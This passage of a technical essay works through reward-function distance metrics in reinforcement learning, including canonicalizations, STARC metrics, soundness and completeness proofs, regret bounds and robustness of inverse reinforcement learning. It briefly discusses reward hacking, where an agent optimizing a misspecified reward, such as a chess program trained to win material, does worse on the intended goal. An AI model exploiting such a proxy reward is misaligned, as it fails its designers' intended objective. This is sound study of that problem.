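This quantity is the temporal-difference error from reinforcement learning, which measures how much better or worse one observed step turned out than V predicted. Its average over next states is the advantage, so averaging the output of VALPotential gives VAL.

VALPotential is linear and keeps each reward in its class. It fails the condition that all rewards in a class have the same output, because it removes shaping but not redistribution. In the earlier example, one reward gives 4 and 0 for two equally likely next states, and the other gives 0 and 4. V is the same under both, so their VALPotential outputs still differ by 4 in each entry. VAL removes this difference by averaging over next states.

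In the running example, VALPotential agrees with VAL on the four possible transitions, since each action has only one result, but the two differ on impossible transitions. With the uniform policy, VALPotential gives A 1/8 for choosing to stay in state 1 and landing in state 2. It gives 1,000,000 + 1/8 to a copy of A whose reward for that transition is a million. After normalizing with the L2 norm, A and the copy are 1.34 apart instead of 0. The EPIC-like map that put them 1.18 apart earlier was VALPotential for the policy that always stays.

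VALPotential is an EPIC-like canonicalization for any policy. The remark about different environments is correct here, because only shaping has to cancel, and it cancels whatever transition function we use to compute V. EPIC's own canonicalization is a case of VALPotential. It arises when every action leads to a state drawn from one fixed distribution, regardless of the current state, and the policy also draws its actions from a fixed distribution. V(s) is then the average reward for leaving s plus a constant. Shaping with this V gives exactly EPIC's map, which is why EPIC doesn't need the real transition function.

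## Minimal canonicalization

VAL gives a different representative for every policy, and nothing in the problem favours one policy over another. We can avoid the choice by taking the smallest reward function in each class. For a norm n, a canonicalization function c is minimal if, for every reward function R,

n(c(R)) ≤ n(R') for every R' in the class of R.

Here n must be a norm on the space of all reward functions, because the definition compares c(R) with rewards that c never produces. The range of J can't be used to choose among the members of a class, because it is the same for all of them.

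Skalse and colleagues introduced minimal canonicalizations because these tighten the bounds on regret. They note that a norm may have no minimal canonicalization, or more than one, but prove that every weighted L2 norm has exactly one.

### The proof for L2 norms

A weighted L2 norm gives each transition a positive weight w(s,a,s'):

‖R‖² = Σ w(s,a,s')·R(s,a,s')²,

where the sum runs over all transitions. The ordinary L2 norm has all weights equal to 1. Two rewards R1 and R2 are perpendicular if Σ w·R1·R2 = 0.

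As before, N is the subspace of trivial rewards, so two rewards are in the same class exactly when their difference is in N. Let X be the set of rewards perpendicular to everything in N. Every reward R can be written in exactly one way as a sum R_X + R_N, with R_X in X and R_N in N. Define c(R) = R_X.

This map is a linear projection whose null space is N, which makes it a canonicalization function.

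To see that c is minimal, take any other member R' of the class. It has the form R_X + T for some trivial T, and since R_X and T are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖R'‖² = ‖R_X‖² + ‖T‖².

So R' is at least as long as R_X, and they have equal length only if T = 0. Each class therefore has exactly one smallest member, and no other map can be minimal for the same norm.

A perpendicular projection never lengthens a vector, so c(R1) and c(R2) are never further apart than R1 and R2, and an error in a learned reward can't grow at this step. VAL can lengthen a vector. With the uniform policy, it raises the L2 norm of reward A from 1 to 1.275.

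The smallest representative is unique only if every weight is positive. If we weight each transition by its probability τ(s'|s,a), impossible transitions get a weight of zero, and their entries in the representative can take any value.

### Finding the smallest representative

In the environment with 32 states and 4 actions, the class of a reward has 4,000 dimensions. For the L2 norm, we can work out the best S'-redistribution by hand, so we only need to find the potential.

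Let r(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S')] be the expected reward for taking action a in state s. A reward R' is in R's class exactly when there is a potential Φ such that, for every s and a, the expected value of R' over next states is

x(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s).

Suppose we have fixed Φ. For each state and action, we need the entries R'(s,a,s') with the smallest sum of squares among those that average to x(s,a) under τ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

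x(s,a)² = (Σ τ(s'|s,a)·R'(s,a,s'))² ≤ Σ τ(s'|s,a)² · Σ R'(s,a,s')²,

so the sum of squares is at least x(s,a)²/Σ τ(s'|s,a)². The entries reach this bound when they are proportional to the transition probabilities. It remains to choose Φ to minimize

Σ over (s,a) of (r(s,a) + γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s))² / Σ over s' of τ(s'|s,a)².

This is a weighted least-squares problem with |S| unknowns, one for each value of Φ. The smallest representative is then

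c(R)(s,a,s') = x(s,a)·τ(s'|s,a) / Σ τ(s''|s,a)²,

where the sum in the denominator runs over all next states s''.

The recipe assigns 0 to impossible transitions and gives likely next states more of the reward than unlikely ones. Suppose an action has x = 2 and leads to one state with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.1. The recipe assigns about 2.20 to the first and 0.24 to the second, with a sum of squares of 4.88. VAL would assign 2 to both, with a sum of squares of 8, and would also assign 2 to every next state the action can't reach.

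In the running example, every action has one certain result, so all the denominators are 1. For reward A, the sum to minimize is

(½Φ(1))² + (½Φ(2) − Φ(1))² + (1 − ½Φ(2))² + (½Φ(1) − Φ(2))².

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 3Φ(1) = 2Φ(2) and 3Φ(2) = 2Φ(1) + 1, so Φ(1) = 0.4 and Φ(2) = 0.6. The table compares the result with A and with VAL for the uniform policy.

| Member of A's class | Stay 1 | Move 1 | Stay 2 | Move 2 | Impossible entries | L2 norm |
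|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| VAL, uniform policy | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 | −0.625 | same as the possible ones | 1.275 |
| Minimal | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.837 |

Most of VAL's extra length comes from the copies on impossible transitions. Without them its norm would be 0.90, which is still more than the minimum.

By symmetry, the minimal representative of B is 0.7, −0.4, −0.2, −0.1 in the same order. After L2 normalization, half the L2 distance between A and B is 0.80. With VAL and the uniform policy, it is 0.83.

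### The part of a reward that policies can act on

The perpendicular projection can be interpreted using occupancy measures, which are vectors of expected discounted transition counts. J(π) is the dot product of R with the occupancy measure of π, so a reward is trivial exactly when it is perpendicular to every difference between two occupancy measures. The space X therefore consists of all linear combinations of these differences. The L2-minimal form of R is the projection of R onto X, which removes the part of R that has no effect on how policies compare.

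For the four deterministic policies in the example, the occupancy measures on the possible transitions are as follows.

| Policy | Stay 1 | Move 1 | Stay 2 | Move 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in state 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stay in both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in state 1, move in state 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Move in both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Take u = (1, −1, 1, −1), the difference between staying in both states and moving in both. Take v = (−1.5, 0.5, 1.5, −0.5), the difference between the best policy for A and the best policy for B. These two vectors are perpendicular and span X. To project A onto u, we divide the dot product of A and u by the squared length of u, which is 4. The dot product is the difference in J between the two policies, 1 − 0 = 1. For v, the difference in J is 1.5 and the squared length is 5. This gives

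c(A) = 0.25u + 0.3v and c(B) = 0.25u − 0.3v,

which match the values found by least squares. A and B agree that staying everywhere beats moving everywhere, and they disagree completely about which state to stay in. The second component is the longer of the two, so the distance between A and B is closer to the maximum of 1 than to 0.

Skalse and colleagues use this picture to explain why STARC metrics track regret. Each reward defines a linear function on the set of occupancy measures, and the worst-case regret depends on the angle θ between the directions in which two rewards' functions increase. Every STARC distance is within constant factors of θ. With the minimal form and the L2 norm, half the L2 distance is exactly sin(θ/2). For A and B, θ is about 107 degrees. VAL's representatives lie in a space tilted relative to X, so the angle between them is somewhat different.

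### Why other norms can fail

The existence proof relies on perpendicularity, which only L2 norms provide. Skalse and colleagues say that the proof does not settle whether minimal canonicalizations exist for other norms. A canonicalization function must be linear, and choosing the smallest member of each class is often not linear.

The problem is easiest to see in an environment with one state and three actions. The agent always returns to the same state, so potential shaping can only add a constant to the three rewards. To make the rewards as small as possible, we subtract their mean for the L2 norm, their median for L1, and the midpoint between the largest and the smallest for L∞. Subtracting the mean is linear, but subtracting the median isn't. The rewards (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) all have a median of 0, so they don't change. Their sum is (1, 1, 1), which has a median of 1 and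 becomes (0, 0, 0). A linear map would have to leave the sum unchanged, so this environment has no minimal canonicalization for L1.

The L∞ norm, the size of the largest entry, already fails in the running example. Under reward A, an agent that starts in state 2 earns 2 if it stays there forever and 0 if it never stays in state 2. Shaping shifts both totals equally, so the gap is 2 for every reward in A's class. If no entry is larger than M in size, every discounted total lies between −2M and 2M, so the gap is at most 4M and M must be at least ½. Subtracting ½ from every reward in A, which is a form of shaping, gives M = ½. No other values on the possible transitions achieve this, because a gap of exactly 4M requires the highest reward at every step of the best path and the lowest at every step of the worst paths.

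The four impossible entries don't affect any total, so each can take any value between −½ and ½. The class of A therefore has infinitely many smallest members. In a random environment, the same freedom can also apply to possible transitions. Where the expected reward x(s,a) is below the maximum, we can shift reward among the next states without increasing the largest entry.

Fixing the impossible entries at 0 would make the choice unique for A but would not make the map linear. The smallest members of B's class have ½ for staying in state 1 and −½ on the other possible transitions. A linear map would send A + B to the sum of the two outputs, which has 0 for staying and −1 for moving, and therefore an L∞ norm of 1. Subtracting ½ from every entry of A + B gives a member of the same class with a norm of ½, so no canonicalization function is minimal for L∞ here.

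Whether L1 has a minimal canonicalization depends on the environment. It has one in the two-state example, but not with one state and three actions. In the two-state example, we can shape each reward so that moving gets zero reward in either state, and set the impossible entries to 0. Shaping the result with any further potential Φ lowers the total absolute value of the two rewards for staying by at most (|Φ(1)| + |Φ(2)|)/2, and raises that of the two rewards for moving by at least as much. This map is therefore minimal, and it leaves both A and B unchanged.

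### How expensive it is

Skalse and colleagues left minimal canonicalizations out of their experiments, calling them "prohibitively expensive to compute" and better suited to theory. They also write that in small environments one can compute STARC metrics exactly, in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

For the L2 norm, the first statement is too strong for the tested environments. With 32 states and 4 actions, the recipe has 128 squared terms and 32 unknowns. VAL also requires solving 32 linear equations to find the value function. The matrix in the least-squares problem depends only on τ and γ, so we can factorize it once per environment and reuse it for every reward. The experiment had 49,152 pairs of rewards but only 192 environments, so it would have taken 192 small factorizations. The calculation seems to need a lot of computation only if a solver treats all 4,000 dimensions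 of the class as unknowns.

The same approach is practical for thousands of states. With 10,000 states, the matrix has 100 million entries, which fit in an ordinary computer's memory.

For L1 and L∞ we can also eliminate redistribution by hand. The term for each state and action becomes |x(s,a)| divided by the probability of the most likely next state for L1, and |x(s,a)| for L∞. Both problems are then linear programs whose main unknowns are the |S| values of Φ. One is easy to solve with 32 states, but we have to solve a new one for each reward, and the result may not be a canonicalization function.

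The experiments did include a related map called MinimalPotential, which minimizes the norm over potential shaping alone. Skalse and colleagues chose it because it is easier to compute. They report results for the L1 and L2 norms but not for L∞, where their optimization algorithm did not converge. This is a limitation of the algorithm, since the L∞ problem is again a linear program.

In large environments, we can replace the table of potentials with a neural network. Jenner and Gleave (2022) did this in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, but their purpose was to make learned rewards easier for people to read. They used gradient descent to search for the potential that minimized the average of |R| or log(1 + |R|) over transitions. They used a table of potentials for a 10 × 10 grid and mostly small neural networks for mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered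 car has to get up a hill. On the grid, the method recovered something close to a simple goal reward that they had disguised with random shaping. Rewards learned from preferences or demonstrations remained noisy.

Their problem is easier than full minimal canonicalization because it leaves out redistribution, so each sampled transition gives an unbiased estimate of the objective. The recipe above has the expectation over next states inside the square, so in a stochastic environment it needs two independent next states for the same state and action, which usually requires a simulator. It also needs Σ τ(s'|s,a)², whereas VAL needs only samples.

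In continuous environments with deterministic dynamics, the ordinary L2 norm fails. The possible transitions have zero volume among all combinations of state, action and next state, so redistribution can bring the norm of any reward down to zero, leaving nothing to normalize. We would have to weight transitions by their probability instead, and fix the impossible entries by convention. The objection about computation therefore holds for large and continuous environments, and partly for norms other than L2, but not for the L2 norm in small environments.

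### The smallest reward under shaping alone

If we remove only potential shaping, each class is smaller and has a different smallest member. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) describes this member using vector calculus. It treats states as points and transitions as arrows between them, and calls the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) the gradient of Φ. The corresponding divergence at a state is the sum of the rewards on transitions out of it, minus γ times the sum of the rewards on transitions into it. In general, each transition and state has a weight, which we can set to 1 here.

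They prove that every reward is the sum of two perpendicular parts, a gradient and a reward with zero divergence everywhere. Each class of rewards that differ only by potential shaping therefore has exactly one divergence-free member. By the same Pythagorean argument as before, this member also has the smallest L2 norm in its class. The map from each reward to this member is an EPIC-like canonicalization.

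EPIC uses a different member. With uniform weights over all states and actions, its map shapes the reward so that the rewards on transitions out of each state average to zero. The rewards on transitions into a state generally don't, so the divergence isn't zero. The table shows the results for reward A with all eight transitions included.

| Transition | EPIC | Divergence-free |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 1, either action | −0.0625 | −0.1 |
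| State 1 to state 2, either action | 0.0625 | −0.05 |
| State 2 to state 1, either action | −0.3125 | −0.2 |
| State 2 to state 2, stay | 0.8125 | 0.85 |
| State 2 to state 2, move | −0.1875 | −0.15 |
| L2 norm | 0.952 | 0.922 |

Under EPIC's map, the rewards for leaving state 1 add up to 0 and those for entering it add up to −0.75, so the divergence there is 0 − 0.5 × (−0.75) = 0.375. In the divergence-free version, the sums are −0.3 and −0.6, so the divergence is −0.3 − 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.

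Jenner and colleagues define rewards only on transitions that are possible in the environment. If we drop the four impossible transitions from the example, the divergence-free form of A becomes −0.2, −0.1, 0.7, −0.4, the same as the full minimal canonicalization. The two forms match in deterministic environments when only possible transitions count, but they differ in random environments.

### The standard metric for inverse reinforcement learning

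*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) builds its standard metric, which halves the L2 distance, on the L2-minimal form. The metric depends only on τ and γ, so theorems about it don't depend on an arbitrary policy, as they would with VAL. Non-trivial rewards with opposite policy orderings are at a distance of 1. Because the projection is orthogonal, trigonometry shows that changing R by at most ‖c(R)‖·sin(2 arcsin ε) in L2 norm moves it by at most ε under the metric, for ε up to about 0.71. Skalse and Abate give this bound with ε/2 in place of ε, which fits the distance before halving.

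Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an agent's policy, using a behavioural model f that maps each reward to the policy an agent with that reward would follow. One common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)). Here Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how consistently the agent picks better actions. People don't follow such a model exactly, so Skalse and Abate ask how wrong the inferred reward can be when the data come from a different model g.

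They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

- whenever f(R1) = g(R2), the distance between R1 and R2 is at most ε;
- whenever f(R1) = f(R2), the distance is also at most ε;
- f can produce every policy that g can produce;
- f and g are different.

One theorem concerns an observer who has the wrong discount factor. Let f_γ be a behavioural model that gives the same policy for any two rewards that differ by potential shaping with γ. If γ1 ≠ γ2, however close the two are, then f_γ1 is not ε-robust to misspecification with f_γ2 for any ε < 0.5. This holds for every discount γ3 in the metric and every transition function under which at least one state has actions with different results.

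The running example shows why. Suppose an observer assumes a discount of 0.6, while the real one is 0.5. Shaping with 0.6 and Φ = (0, 1000) has no effect on the policies this observer expects. Under the real discount, it adds a bonus of 100 for arriving in state 2, because 0.6Φ(s') − Φ(s) is the harmless term 0.5Φ(s') − Φ(s) plus 0.1Φ(s'). The observer therefore can't distinguish A with this bonus from A with a penalty of the same size, although the distance between them is almost exactly 1. If the metric uses the observer's discount instead, the same construction works with rewards that the real agent treats alike. In either case, the inferred reward would have to be within ε of both rewards, which the triangle inequality rules out if they are more than 2ε apart. Since their distance can be almost 1, the threshold for ε is 0.5.

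Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly perpendicular, but by the formula sin(θ/2), a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and perpendicular rewards are 0.71 apart. This discrepancy does not affect the theorem. They also prove a similar result, with the same threshold, for an observer who has the wrong transition function.

Small errors in the observed policy can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward. If f is continuous, then for every ε < 1 and δ > 0 there are two rewards more than ε apart whose policies are within L2 distance δ of each other. For example, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 stays in state 2 with a probability of about 0.504 under the reward 0.01A and 0.498 under −0.01A, yet the two rewards are at the maximum distance of 1. Requiring all rewards to have the same L2 norm doesn't solve the problem, because adding a large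 trivial reward to both increases their norms without changing how they rank policies.

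## Why a small distance limits regret

Robustness results like these are reassuring only if an agent that optimises a reward within a small STARC distance of the intended one can't do much damage.

Let R1 be the reward the designer wants and R2 the one the agent optimises. Suppose the agent moves from a policy π1 to a policy π2 that R2 ranks at least as high. The designer then loses J1(π1) − J1(π2). The worst-case regret is the largest loss of this kind, divided by the range of J1. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for all rewards R1 and R2 and all policies with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1),

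J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1,R2).

U may depend on the environment, but the same U must work for every pair of rewards and every pair of policies. The range is on the right-hand side to avoid dividing by zero when R1 is trivial.

Every STARC metric is provably sound, but soundness alone is easy to achieve. A distance that is 0 for rewards with the same policy ordering and 1 for all others is sound with U = 1, because regret never exceeds 1. Excluding such crude distances also requires a lower bound, which the next section covers.

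### Why the range, and why any two policies

A loss of 0.15 is hard to interpret without knowing the largest possible loss. Multiplying A by 100 raises the loss from the same change of policy to 15. Dividing the loss by the range of J1 removes the effect of scale, and the result always lies between 0 and 1.

Dividing by the length of R1 would also remove the scale, and the weaker bound for EPIC does this. But the length can be large for reasons unrelated to policies. If A assigns a million to an impossible transition, its L2 norm is about a million, and the difference of 1.5 between the best and worst policies looks negligible by comparison. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss close to the whole range between the best and worst policies should count as large, however long the reward vector is.

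The definition also covers all pairs of policies, whereas the bound that Gleave and colleagues prove for EPIC covers only optimal ones. It includes the optimal case because if π1 is best under R1 and π2 is best under R2, then π2 scores at least as high as π1 under R2. But training rarely reaches the optimum. An agent may start from a decent policy, perhaps one copied from demonstrations, and improve it under R2. The designer wants to know how much worse the policy could become under R1 during that training.

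We need a bound on the size of the loss, because requiring no loss at all is too strict. Skalse (2025), in his doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In his example of a hackable pair, training a good chess program to win material can make it lose more games. He proves that two rewards are unhackable only if they rank policies the same way or at least one of them is trivial. Even A and a copy of A with an extra 0.001 for staying in state 1 are hackable, although the worst possible loss between them is a thousandth of the range.

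### The proof, step by step

Start with any two rewards whose entries differ by at most δ. At each step, the expected rewards under a given policy also differ by at most δ, and the discounted weights of all steps add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). So for every policy π,

|J1(π) − J2(π)| ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

δ is the L∞ distance between the rewards. To use another norm p, we need a constant c such that the L∞ distance is at most c times the distance under p. This constant always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. For L2, c = 1, since no entry of a vector is larger in absolute value than the vector's L2 norm. In an infinite environment, c may not exist. For example, two rewards can differ by 1 in a tiny region and hardly at all on average, and an agent that stays in that region collects the full difference at every step. We write K_p for c/(1 − γ).

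Now suppose that J1 and J2 differ by at most D for every policy, and that J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1). Then

J1(π1) ≤ J2(π1) + D ≤ J2(π2) + D ≤ J1(π2) + 2D.

The loss is at most 2D. The factor of 2 appears because R2 may undervalue π1 and overvalue π2 at the same time.

We can apply both inequalities to the standardized rewards s(R1) and s(R2) because s(R2) ranks policies exactly as R2 does. The ranking is the same because c(R2) is in R2's class and normalizing only divides by a positive number. Since m is admissible, there is a constant K_m such that p(x − y) ≤ K_m·m(x,y), so vectors that are far apart under p can't be close under m. The loss under s(R1) is therefore at most 2·K_p·K_m·d(R1,R2), and this bound needs only that half of admissibility.

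The next task is to get back from s(R1) to R1. Shaping shifts J by the same constant for every policy, and redistribution doesn't change it, so canonicalizing leaves the difference between two policies as it was. Normalizing divided that difference by n(c(R1)), so we multiply it back:

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ n(c(R1)) · 2·K_p·K_m·d(R1,R2).

If c(R1) is the zero reward, R1 is trivial, so every policy does equally well under it. The original proof has a small gap in this case. It treats only the zero reward as special and states that c maps every other reward to something nonzero. This is false for trivial rewards such as a pure shaping term. In his thesis, Skalse closes the gap by splitting the cases on whether c(R1) is zero.

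It remains to replace n(c(R1)) with the range of J1. Both n and the range of J are norms on Im(c), which is a finite-dimensional vector space. So there is a constant K_s such that

n(c(R)) ≤ K_s · (max J − min J) for every reward R.

Setting U = 2·K_p·K_m·K_s completes the proof.

This last step uses the conditions on c that the earlier steps didn't need. Linearity makes Im(c) a vector space. Because rewards in the same class have the same output, the zero reward is the only trivial reward in Im(c). If there were another, that nonzero output would have a range of 0, and no K_s would be large enough. The argument fails here for maps that remove only potential shaping. In a summary of the paper, Skalse suggests that one could probably drop linearity "with some effort".

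The step also needs finite state and action sets. Suppose R1 depends only on a choice in one state, and the agent reaches that state with probability at most q. The range of J1 shrinks in proportion to q, while c(R1) can keep the same length. In a finite environment, some state is the hardest to reach, which limits the ratio of the length of c(R1) to the range of J1. An infinite environment may contain states with arbitrarily small q, and then K_s doesn't exist.

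### The numbers for A and A + 0.1B

Let A be the intended reward, and suppose the learned reward is A + 0.1B, which adds a bonus of 0.1 for staying in state 1. We use the standard metric, which is based on the L2-minimal form. With the vectors u and v from before,

c(A) = 0.25u + 0.3v and c(A + 0.1B) = 0.275u + 0.27v.

The angle between them is 5.6 degrees and the distance is 0.049.

If A + 0.1B ranks π2 at least as high as π1, then the loss under A from switching from π1 to π2 is at most 0.1 times the gain under B. The range of J under B is 1.5, so the loss can't exceed 0.15, which is 0.10 of the range of J under A. The following two policies reach that limit, so it is the worst-case regret.

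| Policy | J under A | J under B | J under A + 0.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π1: move in state 1, stay in state 2 with probability 1/7 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| π2: stay in state 1, move in state 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

The learned reward gives π1 and π2 the same expected return, so an agent optimizing it could drift from π1 to π2. If the bonus were slightly larger, π2 would have the higher return.

The regret between optimal policies is 0, because moving to state 2 and staying there is best under both rewards. Evaluating only fully trained agents would therefore reveal no problem with A + 0.1B. The worst case involves two policies that are both poor under A. An agent that starts by staying in both states can't end up doing worse under A, since every policy that A + 0.1B ranks at least as high is also at least as good under A. Worst-case regret is a cautious measure, and a designer who knows the starting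 policy may be able to rule out much of it.

In this environment, the proof's constant K_p is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and K_m is also 2 because m halves the L2 distance. The length of c(A) is 0.837, which is 0.558 times the range of 1.5. Multiplying K_p, K_m, this ratio and a factor of 2 for switching policies gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 0.558 = 4.46. The bound on regret is 4.46 × 0.049 = 0.22, a little over twice the true regret. A has the largest ratio of length to range of any reward in this environment, so 4.46 is also the proof's value of U for all rewards.

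The slack builds up as follows.

| Quantity | True maximum | Limit in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in J between s(A) and s(A + 0.1B) | 0.108 | 0.197 |
| Loss under s(A) | 0.179 | 0.393 |
| Loss under A | 0.15 | 0.329 |
| Loss as a share of the range | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Most of the slack in the bound comes from the first inequality, which allows for an agent that spends all its time on the transition with the largest error. The inequality also replaces that error, 0.080, with the L2 distance, 0.098. Skalse and colleagues note that K_p needn't be the smallest possible constant and can be tightened for particular metrics.

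U cannot be tightened below about 2.40. If the intended reward is 2A + B and the learned one is A + B, their distance is 0.209. The best policy for A and the best policy for B have the same J under A + B, but moving from the first to the second lowers J under 2A + B by half its range, so U must be at least 0.5/0.209. Checking all other directions in the u-v plane confirms that 2.40 is enough. The proof's constant is a bit less than twice this value.

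Regret can't exceed 1, so in this environment the bound gives no information for distances above 1/4.46, or about 0.22. Distances can be as large as 1, so this covers most of the metric's range.

### What minimality improves

Skalse and colleagues say that minimal canonicalizations lead to tighter regret bounds. The tighter bound comes from the last step of the proof. The range of J1 is the same for every member of R1's class, while n(c(R1)) is smallest when c is minimal for n, so a minimal canonicalization gives the smallest possible K_s.

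In his thesis, Skalse also proves a lemma comparing the lengths of c(R) and R, and notes that the lemma's constant is 1 when c is a perpendicular projection. The soundness proof doesn't need this lemma because it compares c(R1) with the range of J1, not with R1.

A smaller constant doesn't always give a smaller bound, because changing c also changes the distance. With VAL for the uniform policy, the distance between A and A + 0.1B is 0.048, slightly less than with the minimal form. But VAL's representative of A has length 1.275, which raises the multiplier from the minimal form's 4.46 to 6.80 and the bound from 0.22 to 0.33.

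With the L2 norm for n, minimality guarantees a better constant, but not a better bound for every pair of rewards. For example, one valid canonicalization function gives A its minimal representative, adds 1 to B's minimal representative on one impossible transition, and extends linearly to all other rewards. The multiplier for A is still 4.46, but the distance from A to B falls from 0.80 to 0.77, so the bound for this pair is lower than with the minimal form. Both bounds are far above 1, so the difference has no practical importance.

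We get the stronger guarantee if we normalize by the range of J instead. The range doesn't depend on c, and by linearity

s(R1) − s(R2) = c(R1/range1 − R2/range2),

where range1 and range2 are the ranges of J1 and J2. If c is minimal for the norm that measures the distance, this vector is as short as it can be for every pair of rewards. The multiplier is the same for every c, because K_s is now exactly 1. For A and A + 0.1B, with the full L2 distance for m, the bound is 0.22 with the minimal form and 0.34 with VAL.

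### Turning a distance into a regret figure

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends reward distances for offline evaluation when the true rewards are available. Whether a distance such as 0.026 is reassuring depends on the environment.

In one example, an agent chooses left or right once, at the start, and then stays in a second state, where it can press a button at every step. The intended reward gives 1 for choosing left and nothing else. The learned reward also gives 1/19 for each press. The standard distance between the two rewards is 0.026 for every discount factor γ. With γ = 0.5, all future presses together are worth at most 1/19, so the worst-case regret is about 0.05. With γ = 0.95, they are worth up to 1, as much as choosing left. Under the learned reward, going right and always pressing is then worth as much as going left and never pressing,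 and the worst-case regret is 1.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) in the proof has a real effect in this case, because small errors that the agent can collect for a long time outweigh a choice it makes once. But U doesn't have to grow as γ approaches 1. In the running example it falls slightly, from 4.46 at γ = 0.5 to 4.00 at γ = 0.95. There the agent can always return to either state, so the range of J grows with 1/(1 − γ) and cancels its effect. Hard-to-reach states raise U in the same way as one-time choices.

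A raw distance therefore can't be read as an amount of regret, and the same distance can mean very different risks in two environments. Distances can also mislead within one environment. A and A + B are 0.45 apart, less than halfway along the scale, but under A + B the best policy for A ties with one of the worst, so the worst-case regret is already 1.

One member of the STARC family avoids the conversion. Use the range of J both to normalize and to measure, so that the distance is the range of J under s(R1) − s(R2). Write J1^S and J2^S for the values under s(R1) and s(R2). If R2 ranks π2 at least as high as π1, then J2^S(π1) − J2^S(π2) is at most 0, and so

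J1^S(π1) − J1^S(π2) ≤ (J1^S − J2^S)(π1) − (J1^S − J2^S)(π2) ≤ d(R1,R2).

The left-hand side is the loss as a share of the range of J1, so this metric is sound with U = 1 in every environment and for every γ, whichever canonicalization we choose. The distance between A and A + 0.1B is exactly 0.10, which is their worst-case regret. To compute the metric, we have to find the best and the worst policy under R1, under R2 and under the difference of their standardized forms. In a small environment, that takes six runs of a planning algorithm. In a large one, it requires the policy training that a direct comparison of rewards was supposed to avoid.

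## Why a large distance implies regret

The crude distance that is 1 for any two rewards with different policy orderings is sound, but it can be large even when the worst-case regret is small. For example, adding 0.001 to A for staying in state 1 gives a reward at distance 1 from A, although the worst-case regret is only a thousandth of the range. A designer who trusted this distance would reject a learned reward that is almost perfect. To prevent this, we need a second bound that ensures a large loss is possible whenever the distance is large.

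Skalse and colleagues call a distance d complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all rewards R1 and R2, at least one pair of policies satisfies J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1) and

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≥ L · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1,R2).

They also require d(R1,R2) = 0 whenever both rewards are trivial.

Soundness limits the loss for every pair of policies, while completeness only promises that some pair loses at least a certain amount. Write r for the worst-case regret. If d is both sound and complete, then for every non-trivial R1

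L · d(R1,R2) ≤ r ≤ U · d(R1,R2).

The crude distance isn't complete. As the extra reward in the copy of A shrinks, r goes to 0 while the distance stays at 1, so no positive L works. A distance of 0 between all rewards is complete but not sound. Skalse and Abate therefore require both soundness and completeness.

The clause about trivial rewards covers a case that the inequality misses. If R1 and R2 are both trivial, the range of J1 is 0 and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, whatever the distance is. Without the clause, we could take the standard metric, which puts every trivial reward at distance 0.5 from every non-trivial one, and set the distance between any two different trivial rewards to 1. The triangle inequality and both regret bounds would still hold, but the zero reward would be at distance 1 from a reward that gives a million on an impossible transition. We don't need a special clause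 when only one reward is trivial. We can call the non-trivial one R1, and its regret is then 1 because R2 allows any change of policy.

### The proof as geometry

Every STARC metric is complete. The proof represents each non-trivial reward by the direction within the set of occupancy measures in which J increases fastest. The directions for two such rewards, R1 and R2, are separated by an angle θ. If we move through the set at right angles to R2's direction, J2 stays the same but J1 changes, unless the two directions lie on one line. The proof shows that a large distance implies a large θ, and that the set is large enough for such a move.

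The first step turns the distance into an angle. Let x and y be vectors of L2 length 1 that point the same way as c(R1) and c(R2). Then s(R1) = x/n(x) and s(R2) = y/n(y), and the triangle inequality gives

n(s(R1) − s(R2)) ≤ 2n(x − y)/n(x).

The straight-line distance between x and y is at most the angle between them in radians. All norms are within constant factors of each other, so the distance under n is at most a constant times that angle. The same holds for m because m is admissible. This step uses the half of admissibility that the soundness proof didn't need. The standardized rewards point the same way as x and y, so for some positive constant ℓ1, the angle separating them can't be smaller than ℓ1·d(R1,R2). Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a longer argument that uses the trigonometry of the unit ball of n.

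The angle between s(R1) and s(R2) may not be θ, because the image of c can be tilted relative to the set of occupancy measures. To get θ, we project both vectors onto the space X of directions within that set. This projection is invertible on Im(c), since the only trivial reward in Im(c) is the zero reward. An invertible linear map can shrink an angle, but the new angle is at least ℓ2 times the old one, where ℓ2 is the smallest factor by which the map stretches any vector, divided by the largest. Therefore, θ ≥ ℓ1·ℓ2·d(R1,R2).

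Next, we show that the set of occupancy measures contains a small ball. Skalse and Abate consider the policies that take every action with positive probability. Such a policy reaches every state, so we can recover it from its occupancy measure by dividing the count for each state and action by the count for the state. Different policies of this kind therefore have different occupancy measures. The measures also vary continuously with the policy, and the policies and measures both lie in spaces of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. Invariance of domain, a theorem of topology, then implies that these measures form an open set in their space, which contains a small ball. Let ε be the ball's diameter.

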